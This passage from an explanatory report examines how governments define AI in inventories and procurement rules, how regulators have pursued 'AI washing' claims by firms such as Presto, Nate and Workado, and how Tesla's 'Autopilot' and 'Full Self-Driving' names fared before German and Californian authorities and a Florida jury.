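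The exclusion is practical because few agencies could negotiate special terms for every copy of a word processor. But it also gives suppliers a reason to add AI to an existing product instead of selling it separately. A standalone tool that ranks claims would be covered, but the same ranking model inside a widely sold office suite might not be.

The memorandum's contract terms are useful. Agencies must be able to test a system regularly on their own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. Vendors may not train public or commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. For high-impact uses, contracts must also ensure compliance with the risk rules. The memorandum applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date. By contrast, the companion memorandum on using AI covers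 both new and existing systems, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). Its definition of AI includes "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms", according to the law-firm alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, so a supplier can't argue that a model stopped being AI when its weights stopped changing.

### Making suppliers disclose AI

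OMB's purchasing rules don't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to draft a report. OMB lets each agency decide when contractors must disclose such use.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the large catalogue contracts that many agencies buy from, proposed a stricter approach in March 2026. Its draft clause would require contractors to identify any AI system they use in performing a contract, and GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) interprets the clause as covering both AI that a contractor supplies and AI that it uses itself, and as applying to the commercial companies that provide that AI. On that reading, a furniture supplier that answers agency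 emails with a chatbot might have to disclose the chatbot.

After contractors asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left its draft AI clause, 552.239-7001, out of the next update to its catalogue contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The same source notes that the draft doesn't mention vendors' standard commercial terms. GSA planned to add the final version in a later update, so bidders should check whether their current contract includes the clause.

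The clause would move the first decision from the agency to the supplier, which knows much more about its own software. But the supplier would still be classifying its own product, and one that thinks of its regression model as statistics could honestly answer that it uses no AI.

### Canada and the UK start from the decision

Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive applies when technology assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision, whether or not the technology is called AI. An administrative decision is one made under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The directive's examples of techniques include rule-based systems and regression as well as machine learning. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire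 that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels carry more duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The directive doesn't cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public, so the standard covers even a chatbot that answers questions but makes no decisions. It only requires departments to describe their tools, whereas Canada's directive also sets rules for using them.

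These differences matter most for simple programs. In the table below, the rule-based program stops benefits when a recorded income passes a threshold.

| Rule | Rule-based program that stops benefits | System B, a fitted fraud score | Chatbot that only answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California inventory | Doubtful | Covered | Probably not covered |
| US federal inventory | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
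| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| UK standard | Depends on whether the algorithm is complex enough | Covered if its influence is significant | Covered |

Canada's directive is the only one of the four that clearly covers the rule-based program, but its outer limit is vague because almost any office software "assists" an official somehow. Canada and the UK also rely on departments to classify their own tools. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that UK departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. As with New York City's missing bias audits, outsiders can't tell how many of the absent records would describe tools in scope.

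### A learned feature that arrives in an update

Suppose a benefits office signed a five-year contract for case-management software in 2023. The software stores claims and shows staff the oldest first. In January 2026 the supplier sends a routine update with a feature called "smart queue". It uses a model fitted to past claims to put the claims most likely to contain an error at the top of the list. Staff still read every claim, but they check the top ones more closely, and people whose claims are at the bottom wait longer for their money. The price and the contract stay the same.

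The table treats the office as if each rule applied to it in turn.

| Rule | Does it cover the new feature? | How would anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|
| California inventory | Probably, if a place in the queue counts as a simplified output | The next annual survey, if whoever answers it knows the feature is on |
| US federal inventory | Yes, because embedded AI counts | The next annual inventory |
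| US purchasing memorandum | Not under this contract, unless the office exercises an option to renew or extend it | A notification clause, if the office asked for one |
| GSA draft clause | Probably | The supplier's disclosure, once the clause is final and in the contract |
| Canada's directive | Yes, if the queue helps officials decide claims | The department's own duty to reassess a system when its functions change |
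| UK standard | Yes, if the queue significantly influences decisions | The department's own review of its tools |

Most of these rules cover the feature on paper, but only the GSA clause would require the supplier to tell the office about it. The others work only if someone in the office reads the release notes and recognises "smart queue" as a learned model. An official who thinks of the program as a database could leave it off California's list in good faith, because the statute excludes databases. Federal agencies submitted their 2025 inventories by 22 December, so a feature that arrived in January could run for most of a year before the next inventory.

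A new contract wouldn't necessarily help either. If the supplier sells the same program to the general public, the purchasing memorandum would exclude it, since it also has substantial purposes other than AI. If the supplier customised the program for benefits work, the memorandum would apply, but OMB says only that agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new AI features. OMB describes this as a requirement of section 3(g), but that section is about an online library of shared contract materials.

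The office could switch the feature off. California accepted this from its Science Center, which withdrew a security-camera program after confirming that the cameras' automated features were disabled and that it had no plans to enable them. But a new manager can switch a feature back on in seconds, so the office would need to record who may do so and require that person to report it.

When it next negotiates, the office could also ask for notice of any change to how the software orders, scores or flags claims. If the contract requires notice only of "new AI features", the supplier can decide whether a fitted formula is AI. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old one, which would let the office return to the old version if the new queue worked badly.

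The office could also check for itself by keeping a few hundred closed claims in a test copy of the software and listing them after every update. The 2023 version always puts the oldest first, so any other order shows that the supplier has changed something, however it describes the update in its release notes. This check takes little work, but it won't reveal a feature that is switched off by default. Some suppliers of online software also don't give customers a test copy, so the office would have to ask for one before it signs the contract.

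## Testing a vendor's claim that a product uses AI

The supplier of the "smart queue" added a learned model without telling its customer. Many sellers instead advertise AI that does little or isn't in the product, a practice called AI washing. *The First Real Test*, a review of US cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, traces the term to "greenwashing".

Two US agencies have published detailed accounts of what such sellers claimed and what their products did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising. In these cases they apply general bans on misleading statements, so they rarely have to decide what counts as AI. A buyer can avoid that argument too, by asking five questions in order:

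1. What does the claim say in terms that somebody could test?
2. What share of the work does the software do, and what share do people do?
3. What method does the software use, and who built it?
4. What happens to the results when somebody switches it off?
5. Does the seller describe it the same way to buyers, investors and regulators?

### Putting the claim in testable terms

The claim that a product is "powered by AI" is very hard to disprove, because a fitted regression meets the OECD's definition of AI, and a tariff calculation arguably does too. A claim can be tested when it includes a specific task and result, as these four did.

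| Product | What the seller claimed | What somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Workado's AI detector | It recognises AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Its errors on texts of known origin |
| Presto Voice, for drive-through restaurants | It eliminates human order taking | Who enters each order |
| Nate, a shopping app | It buys from any online shop without human intervention | How many purchases the software completes alone |
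| Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" | It targets local people by what they say near their devices | Whether it receives any audio, and where the people live |

Even an exact accuracy figure needs checking. The FTC alleged that Workado lacked adequate evidence for its claim of 98% accuracy and that its AI-text detector was only about 53% accurate. In the announcement, an FTC official compared the product to a coin toss. But the agency's analysis of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), gives 53% as the model's accuracy on AI-generated text outside academia. The figure therefore accounts for AI-written text that the detector misses, but not for human writing that it wrongly flags as AI-written.

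Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 articles, of which AI wrote 100, and the detector flags 53 of those. The false-alarm rates below are invented.

| Human-written articles wrongly flagged | All articles flagged | Share of flagged articles that AI wrote | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 of 900) | 62 | 85% | 94% |
| 53% (477 of 900) | 530 | 10% | 48% |

The detector is useless in the second row because it flags human and AI writing equally often. In the first row it is fairly useful, and its seller could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy even though it misses nearly half of the AI-written articles. A buyer therefore needs both error rates, measured on the kind of text they will submit.

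The settlement, which the FTC later made final, requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. Other vendors don't have this duty, but a buyer can ask them for a similar description.

### Measuring the share of the work that software does

Presto told investors that its voice system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the order that settled the case, describes how the company's own technology handled an order:

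1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. A worker outside the restaurant, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software turned the confirmation back into speech.

In the original version of Presto's product, workers entered every order. "Non-intervention" meant only that nobody inside the restaurant had stepped in, but an analyst who covered Presto's shares assumed it meant no human involvement. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

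So if restaurant staff left 950 of 1,000 orders alone, Presto's measure gave 95%, even though in the original version the software completed none of the 1,000 by itself. Presto didn't reach 95% consistently. In December 2023, it disclosed that the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85%.

The product did use speech recognition, and the SEC calls it "AI-assisted", so a Presto executive exaggerated slightly in January 2023 by complaining that AI was doing "NONE of the work". The claim that the product eliminated human order taking was still false, because turning speech into text is only part of taking an order.

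The alleged gap is larger in the Nate case. Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose app was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping site after a single tap. He allegedly told investors that the software needed people only for a few "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the April 2025 announcement of criminal charges by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the app's actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

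Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations have not gone to trial. Quinn Emanuel reports that he also claimed a "success" rate of 93% to 97%. A success rate doesn't measure automation, because a purchase that a contractor completes by hand is still a success for the customer. According to SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), a notice of the agency's parallel civil case, even the success rate was lower than investors were told.

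A demonstration wouldn't have exposed the problem, since Saniger allegedly gave investors' own orders priority so that they would go through smoothly. Logs of who or what completed each step are better evidence. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. If a vendor withholds this data as a trade secret, the buyer should treat the automation rate as unknown.

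When there are no logs, a vendor's staffing gives a rough estimate of how much of the work is automated. Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 purchases a day and a person needs four minutes for each. With no automation, the work takes about 667 hours a day, which requires about 83 people on eight-hour shifts. With 95% automation, it requires about four. If the vendor claims 95% automation but employs 80 "purchasing assistants", the staffing casts doubt on the claim, although some of them may do other work. Sending several hundred orders at once is another useful test, because software can usually process them much faster than a call centre can.

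### Finding out what method it uses and who built it

Saniger marketed Nate as using AI, machine learning and neural networks (Leiva, 2025). The three terms overlap so much that listing them together adds little. A buyer learns more by asking what data the model learned from, who trained it, and what the program does that a fixed script couldn't.

Saniger seems to have understood the difference between bots and AI. He allegedly assured an investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots", and described competitors' products as "dumb bots". In autumn 2021, as the holiday season approached, he allegedly had engineers build bots to complete some of the purchases. Such bots usually follow fixed steps, so they could have raised Nate's automation rate without making its AI claim any truer. A vendor's reported automation rate indicates how much of the work is done without people, but not whether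 the software uses AI.

Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, claimed that clients' data made its AI better at picking companies before everyone else did. The SEC (2024) found that the firm didn't have the AI and machine learning capabilities it described. Davis Polk, a law firm, adds that Delphia had tried and failed to use clients' social media, banking and shopping data this way. A buyer could have tested the claim by asking which investments had depended on clients' data, without having to define machine learning.

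A vendor that advertises "our AI" may be using another company's. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology, which Presto's filings called "our technology". Workado had not built or trained its model either, according to the FTC complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. The model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado's website also listed blogs and Wikipedia. That training data probably explains much of the gap between 98% and 53%, because customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

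It is normal for a vendor to use another company's model, and a specialist's model may be better than the vendor's own. But the buyer needs to know that the model comes from someone else. Employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest customer if Hi Auto ended the agreement, and it would be sensible for any customer to ask this too.

Cox Media Group's advertisement for Active Listening barely explained how the service worked. Mondaq's *FTC Says Listening Service Was All Talk* quotes the ad's explanation for what "may seem like black magic", which was "it's AI". The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists that Cox and two partner firms bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The Desk (2026) reports that Cox offered territories as small as a 10-mile radius, while the lists held people from across the country.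 A small business could have discovered this mismatch by checking the postcodes of 100 people on its list.

### Switching it off

A product may contain a real learned model that makes no difference to the result. A tester can check by running the same work with and without the model. Where people work behind the product, the test has to exclude their work too. For example, a hypothetical test of a vendor's telephone ordering software might use 1,000 orders under each condition.

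| | Off-site workers on | Off-site workers off |
|---|---|---|
| Software on | 950 correct orders | 300 correct orders |
| Software off | 940 correct orders | 0 correct orders |

The vendor could truthfully say that its AI product gets 95% of orders right. Most of this depends on people, since the software completes only 300 orders alone (top row). The software hardly improves accuracy while workers are present (left-hand column). Its benefit is the labour it saves, so the buyer should ask how much it saves and whether the price reflects that.

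The SEC's order gives enough detail to fill in one part of this table for Presto. The original version could not process any orders without off-site workers. A restaurant chain that had asked for a trial without those workers would have discovered this on the first order.

It is sometimes fairer to compare the model with a simple substitute than to switch it off, because a business without the model would use something else. For system C, the network that ranks job applications, the buyer could compare its ranking with one based on a simple rule, such as years of relevant experience. If the rule finds equally good candidates, the buyer has no reason to pay for the network, whatever the seller calls it.

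Sellers have fair reasons to refuse some of this, particularly if the test disturbs other customers. A trial period with the buyer's own records is a reasonable compromise. If the seller won't allow that either, the contract can make part of the payment depend on the results.

### Comparing what the seller tells different audiences

In October 2022 a senior Presto executive told colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers, because it implied no supervision, "which isn't true". Executives then discussed which term to use with customers. Yet in January 2023 the company gave investors a "non-intervention" rate. Anyone who compared the sales material with the investor presentation could have asked why the terms differed.

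The later corrections show how a true statement can still mislead. Presto changed its filings only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

| Date in 2023 | What Presto disclosed |
|---|---|
| 11 October | Off-site workers enter, review and correct orders, to ensure accuracy |
| 17 November | Over 70% of orders need a worker |
| 14 December | The 70% applies to the few sites testing the newest version, and at most other sites using Presto's technology the figure is 100% |

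Someone who stopped reading in November would have thought the software handled almost 30% of orders everywhere. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate. Restaurant Dive reports that Presto then tested a version called "Pure AI", which passes an order to restaurant staff only when the software can't complete it. The name suggests that the earlier product was not purely AI.

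Comparing a seller's accounts of how many people work behind the product and where the training data came from is more useful than comparing its labels, because a seller can't defend conflicting accounts of those facts. Different labels don't always mean that a seller is lying, since the vendor of system B could defend both "AI" and "statistical method".

An SEC advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI when they report on it to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC has not made this a rule. A company that did this could still choose a very wide definition, but readers would know what it was and could hold the company to it in its advertising.

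### Which charges turned on the word "AI"

| Case | What the charge depended on | Did "AI" need a meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, 2024 | Machine learning that used clients' data | Slightly, since the capability was missing |
| Global Predictions, SEC, 2024 | "AI" forecasts and advice, and a tax service it didn't offer | Yes, for the forecasts and advice |
| Presto, SEC, 2025 | Who took the orders and who owned the technology | No |
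| Nate's founder, SEC and prosecutors, 2025 | Purchases without human involvement | Very little |
| Workado, FTC, 2025 | 98% accuracy | No |
| Cox and partners, FTC, 2026 | Voice data, consent and location | No |
| GenesisAI, SEC, 2026 | Revenue forecasts, valuations and a waiting list | No |

Global Predictions, a San Francisco adviser, relied most on the term "AI" in its marketing. It called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "AI-driven forecasts". The SEC called these claims false in its announcement but didn't explain what the firm's software did instead, so the announcement gives other advisers little idea of how much AI would have been enough. The two advisers paid $400,000 in total.

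GenesisAI ran a marketplace for AI products, so it was an AI company in the ordinary sense. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), it raised $5.3 million from more than 4,000 investors using forecasts that had no reasonable basis and a customer waiting list that didn't exist. The SEC would have had the same case if the marketplace had sold products unrelated to AI.

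Under this approach, unlike under a special law on AI claims, a seller can't escape by arguing about definitions. In Presto's case, the SEC relied on a provision that covers careless statements as well as deliberate ones. But a seller who says only "AI-powered", with no number or description of the work, may give the agencies nothing to measure. The statement also has to matter to investors in an SEC case, or to customers in an FTC case.

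The penalties are often small, too. GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about $109,000, roughly 2% of what the company raised. Presto paid no penalty, and the SEC took its poor finances into account. Cox and its two partners paid $930,000 in total, and final orders from August bind them for 20 years (Rijo, 2026, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*). The orders ban false claims about voice data, consent, geographic targeting and the features of their services. "AI" isn't one of the four subjects, which is sensible because a ban on the word would have been easy to get around.

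Criminal courts can impose much harsher penalties. Quinn Emanuel describes the case of the former head of Kubient, an advertising company whose software supposedly caught 300% more fraud than its rivals' software. The SEC alleged that it had analysed no actual data. He pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day. Most of the SEC's and FTC's cases were settled without any admission of wrongdoing, so courts have said little about when a vague claim becomes illegal. Quinn Emanuel expects Saniger's case to be the first real test. The court had scheduled a status conference for November 2026.

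### What the regulators were saying in late 2026

In an interview on 30 October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Prentice (2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*) that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. He said the "principal concern" is that companies disclose material information accurately, and that if they fail to do so, "enforcement will be present".

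The remarks were about more than AI washing, and Woodcock named no company. Investors were worried that companies had inflated AI spending through circular deals, in which firms fund one another's purchases. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* lists two kinds of fraud that Woodcock's staff look for: scams that use AI to deceive people on social media, and failures by companies to properly disclose their use of AI. The second could cover a company that hides its use of AI as well as one that falsely claims to use it.

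It is unclear whether many cases will follow. The SEC (2026) counted 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline. Investors can also sue without the SEC. Quinn Emanuel cites 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are also using old consumer and licensing laws against overstated products, especially software that companies market as a replacement for a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. In these cases, the legal problem is the claim to replace a professional rather than the claim to use AI.

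The SEC has itself started to use the grander term "superintelligence". Woodcock spoke of "AI and superintelligence" making scams cheaper. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Chairman Paul Atkins praised the opportunities of "super intelligence". *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the chief accountant published a statement on its responsible use in financial reporting on 3 December. Researchers normally reserve the word for a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. If the SEC applies it to accounting software, it will be harder for the SEC to object when a vendor does so.

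### "Agent" as the newest inflated label

Saniger told investors that Nate's app could complete purchases on outside websites by itself. An app that did this would meet most of Nannini and colleagues' narrow modern definition of an agent, and a vendor today would probably call it a shopping agent.

In June 2025, the consultancy Gartner used the term "agent washing" for vendors renaming chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation as agents without adding much ability to act. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real one, though this figure is best treated as a rough guess. The White House budget office tells federal agencies not to count robotic process automation as AI.

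The FTC sued one such seller, Air AI, in August 2025. The company had marketed its conversational AI as a replacement for human sales and customer service staff. The charges concerned promises about earnings and refunds, so the FTC didn't have to decide what an agent is.

The five questions work for agents with small changes. The buyer should ask which steps the system chooses for itself and how often a person approves a step. Instead of switching the AI off, the buyer should compare the system with a fixed script. Suppose a vendor offers a version of system D, which moves customers to cheaper phone contracts. The buyer tries it on 100 contract switches between familiar suppliers, then on 100 where the supplier has rearranged its website or added an unexpected question. A script might complete 95 of the first set and five of the second. A system that completes 90 and 75 is adapting, and has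 a much better claim to be called an agent.

An agent's ability to adapt also makes it riskier. A buyer who only wants the same ten steps repeated may be better off with a script, which is easier to check.

### What the label does to people's judgement

Relabelling a product helps a vendor only if the label changes how people see it. Markus Langer and colleagues tested this in 2022, in two studies with 397 and 622 participants. They described a decision-making system with different terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term changed how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. A survey about "AI" and one about "algorithms" may therefore get different results even if the public's views of the software are the same.

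An AI label doesn't always help the seller. Mesut Cicek and colleagues (2024) showed American adults descriptions of products such as a smart television. The descriptions differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term were less willing to buy, partly because they trusted the product less, and the effect was stronger for riskier products. These were stated intentions, so actual sales could differ. Investors may react differently from shoppers, which would give a company a reason to stress AI to investors and play it down to shoppers.

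Trust matters most when it leads people to stop checking, which is also the worry about carmakers' names for driver-assistance features. A simple precaution for a purchasing committee is to have someone delete "AI", "intelligent" and "agent" from the vendor's proposal before the members read it, so that they judge only the remaining claims. This would have reduced Cox's line about black magic to the claim that needed checking, that the company could identify buyers from their casual conversations.

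### Sellers who say that a product is not AI

Some companies have a reason to deny that their products use AI. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the treatments Cigna covers for that diagnosis. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using the program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued, calling the program an algorithm that replaced the doctors' review. Cigna answered that PxDx was simple sorting technology that used no AI, algorithms or machine learning.

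The denial is plausible for AI and machine learning, since matching codes against a list is very close to applying a fixed rule. It is wrong about algorithms in the ordinary sense, because any sorting procedure is an algorithm. It also does not address the main complaint. If the law requires a doctor to review a claim, a 1.2-second review is a problem whether the list came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

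It isn't clear that avoiding the word would have exempted Cigna from a legal duty, so the case shows a company defending its reputation more clearly than one escaping a duty. Clearview's description of its algorithm as a neutral model is closer to an attempt to escape one, because the company was answering regulators. Employers who decide that New York City's hiring law doesn't cover their tools may be doing something similar, but they rarely have to explain that decision in public.

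California later closed this route for health insurers. A state law in force since January 2025 restricts the use of an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to decide whether care is medically necessary. The law applies whatever an insurer calls its program, because "other software tool" also covers simple sorting programs.

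## Judging the names given to driver-assistance features

A driver-assistance feature steers and brakes a car while a person remains responsible for the driving. If the feature's name leads that person to stop watching the road, people can die. Car regulators have one advantage over the agencies that police AI claims, because engineers have already agreed on a public scale for how much of the driving a feature does.

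### Who watches the road and who takes over

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, published the scale in 2014 as standard J3016 and last revised it in 2021. A level describes a feature while it is switched on, so one car can have features at several levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the feature can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
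| 0 | Driver, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Feature does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Feature does both | Driver | Driver, immediately and perhaps without warning |
| 3 | Feature, in limited conditions | Feature | Driver, after the feature asks |
| 4 | Feature, in limited conditions | Feature | Feature |
| 5 | Feature, wherever a person could drive | Feature | Feature |

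The driver's duty changes most between levels 2 and 3, although the cars may behave alike. Suppose a level 2 car and a level 3 car are travelling along a motorway at 50 km/h. Both keep their lane and their distance, and both drivers are reading email. The level 2 driver is neglecting a duty, while the level 3 driver may be doing nothing wrong. Since 2017, for example, German law has let drivers turn their attention away while a level 3 feature is running, provided they stay ready to take over.

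If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the driver is responsible for noticing it at level 2, but at level 3 the car has to detect it and either deal with it or call the driver back in time. The United Nations rule for level 3 lane-keeping normally requires the car to keep control for at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. At 50 km/h, it travels about 140 metres in that time.

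A feature's automation level depends on what the maker designed it to do, so nobody can tell the level from a video of the car, and the maker classifies its own product. In emails to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2020, Tesla classed the city-driving part of "Full Self-Driving" as level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* criticizes Tesla for wanting to advertise its features as autonomous while regulators treat them as driver assistance.

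A level 2 feature that works well can also lead its driver to stop paying attention. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 km on average, and its owner uses it for 1,000 km a month. By the formula used earlier for the press camera, about 74% of such owners would see no mistake in their first six months. Their experience would then seem to confirm a name that overstates the feature's abilities.

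### What happened in Germany

Germany's motor transport authority asked Tesla in October 2016 to stop using the name "Autopilot". Tesla answered that aviation had long used the word for a system that works with a human operator. That is true, and no aircraft autopilot makes a plane fully autonomous. But the word meant something different to car buyers than to pilots, who train for years and often have minutes to respond. A car buyer may have no training and only a second or two.

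In July 2020 a Munich court ruled on a complaint by the Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that polices unfair competition. The court found that phrases such as "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving" misled buyers into thinking Tesla's cars could drive themselves. Tesla appealed, so the higher court's decision is worth checking before citing the judgment.

Tesla went on using the names in Germany, but it changed one of them in October 2026 while seeking approval to offer Full Self-Driving (FSD) across Europe. *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed "FSD (Supervised)" as "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites after the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the old name misleading. Nobody has confirmed any change to the software. When Dutch regulators approved a restricted version in April,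 they warned that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). Tesla kept the old name in the United States, where it did not need this approval.

### California's case and how it stands

The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asked the California DMV to investigate "Autopilot" in May 2018. Its letter, *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements in Marketing* (2018), cited federal crash investigators' finding that over-reliance on the feature and poor understanding of it could be dangerous. The DMV reached a formal finding seven and a half years later.

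The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising and sought action against its licences to make and sell cars. In its *Accusation In re Tesla Inc. dba Tesla Motors Inc. (Dealer)*, the department argued that Tesla's labels and descriptions together presented level 2 cars as autonomous vehicles. Tesla's website, for example, had said that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

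According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. The first argument would have been more persuasive in a dispute about fairness to Tesla alone, but the DMV's delay doesn't help new buyers understand what the car can do.

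After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Electrek quotes the judge as finding that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of exploiting ambiguity, while "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer licence was at risk.

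Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would suspend neither of Tesla's licences. Oddly, Tesla had to drop "Autopilot", which the judge called ambiguous, but could keep "Full Self-Driving", which the judge called false, because it had already added "(Supervised)". The addition tells drivers that they must supervise the system, but it contradicts the words before it.

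Tesla has sued in California's Superior Court to overturn the finding. According to ArcaMax, it argues that the department never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a driver, and it wants the right to use both old names again. As of the end of 2026, the finding stands unless Tesla's suit succeeds, no suspension has taken effect, and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" remains on sale.

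Buyers who sued on their own behalf have had less success. Their case rests largely on a statement on Tesla's website that cars built since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the buyers couldn't sue as a class because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

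Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged in April 2026 that the millions of cars with hardware fitted from early 2019 to early 2023 can't drive without supervision. A legal claim based on the product's name might avoid the appeals court's objection, since everyone who paid for "Full Self-Driving" presumably saw those words. But buyers would then have to prove what the name led them to believe.

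### The Florida verdict and the manual

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet and the couple beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's third of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

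The jury decided claims of defective design and failure to warn, so its verdict isn't a ruling on the word "Autopilot". Three facts mattered most:

- McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that this made the driver solely responsible.
- McGee testified to having expected the car to brake for an obstacle.
- Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on outside the motorways it was designed for. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, told the jury that other carmakers already used location data to prevent this.

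Tesla's main defence in such cases is that its manual and on-screen warnings tell drivers to pay attention, which they do. Even its report to investors, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), states in a footnote that the driver must supervise and that the feature "does not make the vehicle autonomous". A driver who ignores repeated warnings is clearly at fault, and the Florida jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame.

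The defence is weaker when the question is how the name affects drivers, because they see the name far more often than the manual. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports Cummings's testimony that drivers had trouble accessing the manual and that Tesla already had a problem with drivers ignoring the car's warnings. A company that knows people ignore a warning can't rely on the warning alone.

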